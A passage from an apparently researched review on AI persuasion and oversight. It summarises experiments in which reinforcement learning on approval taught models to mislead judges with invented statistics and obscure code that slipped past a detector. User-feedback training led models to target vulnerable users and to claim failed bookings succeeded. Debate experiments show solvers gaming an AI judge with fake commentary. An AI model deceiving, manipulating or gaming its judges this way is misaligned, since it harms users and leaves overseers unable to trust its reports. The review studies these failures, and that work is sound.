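| Reading, specialized | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the judges had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

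In signal detection terms, judges might accept more wrong answers because they have become more lenient or because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leniency alone cannot easily explain the result for the specialized reward. The model was right about half the time, so a judge who approved everything would have been wrong in about half of cases. These judges were wrong in 58.5%, which suggests that they had also become worse at telling the two apart.

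Before reinforcement learning, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant passages when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics that, according to Wen and colleagues, the model had made up. The programs models wrote also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, a program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training had passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

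As a control, the researchers rewarded the same kinds of models for correct answers instead of approval. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the judges were misled far less often. The researchers therefore concluded that rewarding approval had taught the models to exploit people's weaknesses. Ordinary monitoring might not catch this, because a detector that was nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on code from the models trained for approval.

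### The dispute over the result

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and concluded that errors in its setup had produced much of the effect. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and ICLR Blogposts also published it as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary human feedback training produces models that mislead people, though they do not dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to do so.

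The main problem Chandna and colleagues found was in the reading task. The training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When they repeated the training, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

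In the selection model's terms, quality could hardly improve, so any gain in reward had to come from rhetoric. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

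In a further test, the researchers kept the newer model and the other changes but cut the stories again. Accuracy remained close to chance, as they expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their repeat of the original setup. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt seems to have removed the decline. The researchers did not have the computing budget to find out which.

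They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favored dense code, which would be harder to read for reasons unrelated to persuasion. They did not retrain the programming model or test the specialized reward for reading.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real evaluators do not have time to check a long document. This is a fair defense of the reward model, since judges in scalable oversight usually know less than the system, but a weaker defense of shortening the story given to the model that answers the questions, because that model then usually had no way to find the answer.

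Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge the corrected model's answers, so their critique leaves an important question open. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before when it is wrong, because the selection model predicts that quality and rhetorical force will usually rise together. The original experiment remains good evidence that a model trained on a reward that cannot detect errors can mislead people, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect is when the model can learn to be right.

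### Users who reward manipulation

Developers can also collect rewards from the people who use a system, for instance through thumbs-up buttons. Carroll had already co-led a study of this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues' *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They created four settings in which misleading or indulging a user might pay:

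- In therapy-style conversations, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug use.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see that it had.
- In advice conversations, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the user's opinion was apparent from the question.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, did the same.

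Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users in which only a minority would. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The selection model's single score hides this possibility, because a system that can tell its judges apart can use rhetoric only where it works. An average over all users would show hardly any change, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

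Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior in two ways. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the behavior, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes had a side effect. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of traveling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might not notice this behavior, though they would eventually have noticed the lies.

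The researchers also let the model reason privately in writing before it replied to users. In this reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when it was planning to deceive them. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Still, it suggests that a model could easily appear to comply with a rule allowing manipulation for a person's own good, since training can produce the justification along with the behavior.

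The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic and argue only that some small fraction of real people would give feedback like this. A paid rater is also harder to target than a user, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. But Chandna and colleagues accept that user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

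### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied a finished product, GPT-4, instead of training a new model. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, they observed Boston Consulting Group staff using it to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the group was 72 consultants who tried to check the model's suggestions. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number at 244, possibly because that count includes people who did not try to check the suggestions. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked for clarification or justification.

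When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it more intensely instead of reconsidering. Walsh describes three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pushed further, it apologized, flattered them and gave assurances of its effort and openness, but kept the conclusion. If they still persisted, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the volume of data, much of it unrequested, could overwhelm people into overriding their own expert judgment.

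Questioning an answer is supposed to make it easier to tell whether the answer is right, because a weak case should hold up less well than a strong one. If the model offers extra data, flattery and assurances whether or not its recommendation is sound, they mostly add noise. Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended suggestions even when they were wrong, but the published summaries do not compare its responses on right and wrong recommendations, a comparison the truth-asymmetry test requires.

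Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, also objected that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation under questioning might be reasonable. The study had no version of the model without human feedback training, so it cannot show that rewarding approval caused the behavior, although such a reward would favor it.

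### Evidence from newer models

All the models in these training and consulting studies are old. Wen and colleagues used models released in 2023, and Williams and colleagues used small ones from 2024. Results for more capable systems could differ in either direction. These systems find correct answers more easily, so training has more good answers to reward, but they are also better at persuasion.

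Strong evidence supports the second part. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, comparing AI systems with human persuaders who included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In a separate test, an AI system was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

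The AI system's advantage seems to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After the experts had practiced against the system and reviewed their performance, they could match a version limited to human speed and message length. The extra information may include good reasons, but a judge cannot audit an argument in practice if it arrives faster than they can check it. An AI system can also produce extra claims with little effort, which is one of the conditions under which rewarding approval improves rhetoric more than quality.

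These experiments measured how persuasive finished systems are. They did not test whether rewarding approval made them persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the large effects in such studies have not appeared outside them. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, where people can ignore a message or never see it. Oversight is more like the studies, because the judge's job is to read what the AI system writes.

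## Which kinds of persuasion move judges

Recent experiments suggest that both people and AI judges respond strongly to text that looks like relevant evidence, and often fail to notice when it is wrong. A system that offered only reasons could therefore still mislead an overseer. Arguments for banning non-rational persuasion often assume that flattery, fear and vivid stories distort judges' verdicts most, in which case an overseer would be fairly safe with such a system.

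### Plausible explanations and AI judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers used 180 answers, 96 of them wrong. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only what came with the answer:

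- no explanation
- a plain justification from a model that had to explain why the answer was right
- the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written while producing the answer
- a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as compliments, threats, storytelling or appeals to authority

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
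| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw a justification. The rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain justifications and 12.5 with persuasive rewrites, so deliberate persuasion did no extra harm on average. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, which is why their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. In signal detection terms, their criterion dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues call this pattern "plausibility capture".

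The explanations therefore worked much like flattery added equally to every report, which a judge can offset by raising the criterion. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but the effect was unreliable. One judge's rejection rate rose by 22.7 points, while another's fell slightly. A uniform boost also matters less when a judge compares two explained answers, because both receive it, but AI judges often mark one answer at a time.

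Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added. Generic text about having examined the image carefully reversed the verdict only 10% of the time, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges much stricter. The judges evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer, but they gave it credit without checking it well enough against the image.

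Three AI models also rated how much rhetoric the explanations contained, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the fall in rejections of wrong answers. Threats received the highest rhetoric rating and lowered rejections by 15.2 points, while packing in information received the lowest rating and lowered them by 14.4. Positive emotional appeals had the weakest effect, at 9.1 points, and negative ones were closer to the middle, at 13.5.

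The persuasive rewrites had to keep the original evidence, so every one offered a plausible reason as well as rhetoric. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric adds little once a judge has such a reason, but it didn't test rhetoric alone. No technique's average rating reached 3 out of 5, and more extreme rhetoric might have a different effect.

In a further test on a separate set of image questions, an aid to checking made judges less likely to reject wrong answers. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. Adding a red box around the object that the answer named reduced rejections to 50.3%. The judges seem to have treated the box as further support for the answer rather than as a guide to the part of the image they needed to check. Making an argument easier to follow may not help if the judge doesn't then check it.

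Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations did mislead Luna on the separate set of questions. The eight open-weight judges lost about 20 points on average, while the other four commercial judges lost between 4 and 13. The commercial judges were run with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the results may understate what these models can do, but asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

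### The number of claims

People's political opinions also seem to depend heavily on what looks like information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave AI models different instructions on how to persuade, then counted the factual claims the models made. Models were most persuasive when told to use large quantities of facts and evidence, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved.

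Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using their contests between AI systems and expert persuaders. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while champion-level debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Limiting the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed erased their lead over debaters who had practiced against them. It also cut the AI systems' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

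Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders showed no detectable difference in effect. These are correlations between group averages, and the limit on the AI systems changed their speed and length as well as their claims. But style seems a poor alternative explanation, because the persuaders in 71% of the human conversations said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening, and they did no better than those who had relied on facts.

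The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

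Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That would be non-rational persuasion, even if every sentence stated a reason, because the listener would be responding to the number of arguments rather than their content.

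### Facts and rapport in conversations about conspiracies

Research on conspiracy theories separates facts from emotional appeals more directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then varied the conversation one feature at a time to find out which features mattered:

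| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the instruction to avoid facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The AI used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Belief still fell by about a third as much as in the standard version, but some of that drop may have come from the AI repeatedly saying that the theory was false.

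Belief also fell further in conversations where the AI relied more on facts, counterarguments and credible sources. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not predict a larger fall. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message, which left little room for rapport to develop, had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

The result for brief replies may seem to conflict with the evidence that more claims persuade more. The instruction to be brief halved the number of words and cut the factual claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, yet the effect did not shrink. The cut was fairly small, however. In the political experiments, going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI systems 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the expected loss from the smaller cut is

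4.2 × ln(26.2/17.7) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.5 points.

The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so it could easily have missed a loss of this size. The two findings are compatible, although the experiments used different topics and ways of counting claims.

If persuasion depends mostly on facts, an AI system arguing for a falsehood needs claims that look like facts. In experiments on AI that promotes conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that when standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, about 23% of its checkable claims were false and it raised belief by 11.9 points. Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the share of false claims to 6% and the increase in belief to 4.6 points. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it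 began to present accurate information.

The remaining 4.6 points did not depend on widespread falsehoods. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under this instruction, belief rose by about five points. The model could still mislead by selecting and arranging true statements, which is called paltering. A higher rate of false claims also did not necessarily make a model more persuasive. When newer models argued for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89% false.

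### Cases where emotion matters

Other experiments appear to support the view that emotion corrupts decisions, though some are weaker evidence for it than their summaries suggest. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

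In the personal scenarios, people moved toward a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). Adding the tactics did not change how often people made harmful choices, and people were easier to sway about money than about personal conflicts.

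This is good evidence that a hidden aim is dangerous, but it does not isolate the effect of emotion. An assistant with a hidden aim could use charm or guilt without being given a list of such tactics. Most participants also rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, so even if emotion played a part, they may not have recognized it as manipulation.

AI decision-makers can respond to emotional language too. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that read five other models' answers before choosing its own. In one example, three models gave the right answer in neutral language, while two argued for a wrong answer in emotional language. The decision-maker chose the wrong answer and described the reasons for it as more compelling.

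That example is not representative of the overall results. It comes from a set of questions whose text contained enough information to answer them, and on those questions emotional language did not generally make wrong arguments more effective. On difficult academic questions, appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy the most. When the text left the answer uncertain, all three styles lowered accuracy. Length could matter more than any of these styles. On the questions with enough information, when a single model argued for a wrong answer in three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the larger decision-maker's accuracy fell by about ten points. Ko and colleagues tested rhetorical style on only two models, both small and now old.

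*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared requests containing the same facts with and without emotional expression. In one scenario, an office worker with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings planned to quit and write full-time. Five of the six commercial models were more likely to endorse such premature decisions when the user expressed emotion, while the sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change. The extra length of the emotional messages did not explain the difference.

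The emotion in this experiment came from a person who wanted reassurance, not from an advocate trying to prove a point. An AI system might be able to exploit the same weakness by expressing distress to the model judging its work, but the experiment did not test this. Emotional advocacy can also backfire. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that defendants' emotional statements were "double-edged" when AI models acted as jurors, as psychologists have found with human jurors.

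Emotion may be more important for actions than for beliefs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that conversations that changed attitudes more also changed behavior more, and filling conversations with information was less effective at getting people to act. Evidence that convinces the hospital board that the drug protocol is dangerous may therefore not be enough to get the board to stop using it.

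### What banning rhetoric would cost and what it would miss

These findings seem to weaken the case against banning rhetoric. GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories as much when it only informed them as when it tried to persuade them, although the estimate is uncertain enough that informing could be up to about a third less effective. An instruction to argue only from accurate claims did not detectably weaken arguments against conspiracy theories either. Plain justifications kept the AI judges from rejecting right answers just as well as persuasive rewrites did. A system with good evidence that a drug protocol is killing patients might therefore lose little by sending the board the data and analysis alone.

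This may not hold for every true conclusion. Plenty of evidence already exists against popular conspiracy theories, and an AI system can select the parts that answer a particular believer's doubts. If the evidence about the drug protocol is new, thin or very technical, the board may be slower to accept it, and a patient's story could have more influence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also chose people who were willing to talk through their beliefs, whereas a board can put the report aside.

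The same findings suggest that banning only emotional language would not be enough. A system could send the board 40 plausible claims about the protocol without flattery or harrowing stories. Some might be false, or all might be true but selected from hundreds of findings because they favor one conclusion. The board could check any one of them, but probably not all 40 before its meeting. It may never suspect a problem, whereas an opponent facing an obfuscated argument at least knows that something is wrong.

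Training could make this worse. If developers penalize emotional language but continue to reward approval, the system can still earn approval with more claims and smoother explanations. The strict ban on all non-rational persuasion would also forbid swaying the board with the sheer number of claims, but it would be hard to enforce because the text contains nothing that looks like manipulation. In the experiment with 41 techniques, for instance, the AI raters scored the information-packed explanations as the least rhetorical.

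### From political persuasion to oversight

The setting may explain part of the gap that Tadepalli noticed between laboratory and everyday persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part. The AI systems' effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and their effect on charitable donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

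The fact that persuasion fades is less reassuring in oversight, because a judge's verdict can become a training reward within minutes, and that reward shapes the system even if the judge has second thoughts a month later. An overseer may also read reports from the same system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the persuasive effect or add to it.

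Other differences make the political findings harder to apply to oversight. Most policy disputes have no agreed right answer, so the experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether participants became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants were also talking to a stranger about a subject they may have had no reason to study, whereas an overseer can be an expert with software for checking claims and a record of how often the system has been right. That experience could make the overseer harder to mislead, or more willing to trust the system when it is wrong.

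Making judges responsible for their verdicts might also help. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write social media posts about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in favor of them by about 24 points. Arguments for the theories increased it by 9 points at most, even when they changed private beliefs just as much. People seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe. An overseer who has to sign a verdict might be similarly careful. However, the posts were mock ones, and the penalty for a mistaken approval may be less obvious than the embarrassment of sharing a conspiracy theory.

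## Whether an opposing debater cancels out rhetoric

An overseer who hears from only one AI system has to notice its rhetoric unaided, but in a debate a second system can point it out. This is the main reply to the worry that persuasion corrupts verdicts. Suppose the hospital has a second AI system defend the drug protocol. If the first system describes one harrowing death, the second can tell the board how unusual that death was. If the first flatters the board, the second can too. On this view, rhetoric cancels out between equally skilled debaters, so the verdict depends only on how their reasons compare, and developers don't need to restrict persuasion.

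### What has to be equal

The signal detection model can show what this reply assumes. Suppose the board hears one case for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and accepts the case with more apparent support. As before, apparent support averages 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The difference in support then averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the board chooses correctly Φ(2/√2) = 92% of the time.

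| What the debaters do | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rhetoric, or equal rhetoric in every debate | 2 | 1.41 | 92% |
| Rhetoric equal on average, but varying independently on each side (standard deviation 1) | 2 | 2 | 84% |
| One extra unit of rhetoric for the wrong answer | 1 | 1.41 | 76% |
| No rhetoric, but the liar picks the most appealing of ten wrong answers | 0.46 | 1.16 | 66% |

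Rhetoric cancels completely only if it affects both sides of each debate equally. Equal skill does not guarantee this, because a debater may happen to find a better story in one debate than in another. The last row raises a more serious problem for the reply. A question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a debater who is willing to lie can choose whichever wrong answer the judge will like best, while the honest debater has to defend the right one.

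An opponent can also rebut rhetoric instead of matching it, which may recover some of the lost accuracy. This works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can follow the correction. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that better debaters should produce better verdicts as long as their skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing. If the first system makes a misleading claim about death rates in one sentence and the second needs three pages of statistics to correct it, the board may remember only the claim.

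Theoretical results are more encouraging when a claim breaks down into parts that are not too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues proved that under their protocol honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the protocol relies on the judge to answer each small question correctly, and a judge who responds to style may not do so.

In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewriting one side's speeches moved verdicts toward that side, even though the judges also read an opponent's speeches. This may not refute the reply that an opposing debater cancels out rhetoric, because the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody in the debate objected to the jargon or the fallacies. Without such objections, only 30% of participants correctly identified the rewritten side. Those 88 participants chose it 48% of the time, compared with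 63% for the others. An opponent who pointed out the rhetoric might therefore have helped, although people who notice it may simply be more careful readers.

Liu and colleagues also found an advantage to speaking first that had nothing to do with either side's skill. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Researchers can average out this effect by alternating the order across many debates, but that doesn't help a board that hears only one.

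### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

The best early evidence that an opposing debater cancels out rhetoric came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI debaters had access to a science fiction story of about 7,000 tokens that the judges could not read. One debater argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other for the most tempting wrong answer. After three rounds, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. They scored 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

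The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, without using the correct answers. A language model generated up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it predicted the judge would like best. Selecting for approval in this way should favor rhetoric as well as quality. With two debaters and an AI judge, the selection made verdicts more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones. With a single adviser, the same procedure made verdicts less accurate. Having an opponent therefore changed the effect of the selection from harmful to helpful, as we would expect if the reply is right.

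Yet the rules limited how these debaters could persuade. Each could write at most 150 words per turn, a limit Khan and colleagues introduced partly because AI judges favored longer arguments. A program also checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine, and the AI judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

The judges also lacked information rather than ability, so a debater could often help just by quoting the right sentence. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence, not from exposing bad arguments.

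### Judges who already have an opinion

The board in the hospital example starts by believing that the drug protocol is safe, and a debater defending a popular falsehood can exploit such a belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Each judged factual claims before and after questioning either two opposing AI debaters or a single adviser who was right about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

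Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after talking to a single adviser. For skeptics, the figures were 69% and 64%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Debate was especially good at helping people keep correct beliefs. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions.

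Debate was less effective at correcting mistakes that people were sure of. A third of judges who began with high confidence in a wrong answer changed their minds after a debate. When a single adviser was right and the judge had been wrong, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. An opponent weakens true arguments as well as false ones. Giving the board a skilled defense of the protocol would help protect it if the first system is wrong, but if that system is right, the defense could make the board less likely to stop using the protocol.

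Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific topics, without hiding any text from the judges. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. This is some evidence that debate does more than retrieve quotations. Still, 57.6% is not far above guessing, and the single-adviser group started higher, at 51.3%, so the comparison is imperfect.

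### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In all these experiments, the "liar" was whichever debater had the wrong answer. But someone who sincerely believes a falsehood is not lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore looked at what the debaters believed. They asked four language models about moral dilemmas and contested issues, kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and had the models debate both sides in front of an AI judge.

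All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own views. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It seems at least as likely that the judge, also a language model, shared the debaters' opinions, and that sincere debaters won because they were telling it what it already thought. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, no matter which model argued for it.

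Two other results are less favorable to debate. When a different AI model compared individual arguments without knowing which view the debater held, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. And when the researchers told models about a judge whose values conflicted with the models' own and then let them choose a side, the models often took the judge's side. The last row of the table describes this behavior, in which a debater picks the position the judge will most easily accept. None of the questions had an agreed answer, so the experiment could not show whether either tendency made verdicts less accurate.

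Carro and colleagues also found that the AI judge favored whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, whereas the people reading detective stories did better when the true side spoke first. A rule about speaking order that corrects for one kind of judge could therefore worsen another kind's decisions.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and let the judge see the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed and why, whereas a debater has to argue a side fixed in advance.

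Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges, and made no difference in the other two. The score counts right and wrong answers equally. Where the score improved, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge check less. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% once a critic had spoken, because it had begun to treat the critic's opinion as testimony. Since there were only five pairings, these conditions are only a plausible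 hypothesis.

In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without further rounds of rebuttal in 94–99% of cases. The benefit seems to have come from one competent second opinion, which fits poorly with the idea that rhetoric cancels out as each side answers the other.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update that adds math problems, concludes that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of ability. The results for AI judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues fit this only loosely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of a very small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. But Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than Gemma, also seemed to do worse after debates. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

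### Training a model against its critic

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts by reinforcement learning, which is where the corruption argument predicts the most damage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did so at Google DeepMind (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Each round of their game had four steps:

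1. A solver wrote a solution to a competition-style math problem.
2. A critic, played by the same model with a different prompt, argued against the solution in a limited number of words.
3. A weaker AI judge, which never changed during training, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the rest.

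The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison where they based the solver's rewards on them. In another comparison, they trained the solver with the same judge but no critic.

| Source of reward | Solver's peak accuracy | What happened with further training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Reward kept rising while accuracy fell |
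| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, and what happened after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether answers were correct. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Part of this delay may reflect slower training, because the researchers trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate to keep it stable.

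The solver also behaved differently without a critic. It learned to write with unearned authority, declare problems flawed and insert fake commentary from the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained such commentary. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A solver facing a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. An opponent therefore prevented much of the solver behavior that a limit on persuasion would otherwise have to prevent.

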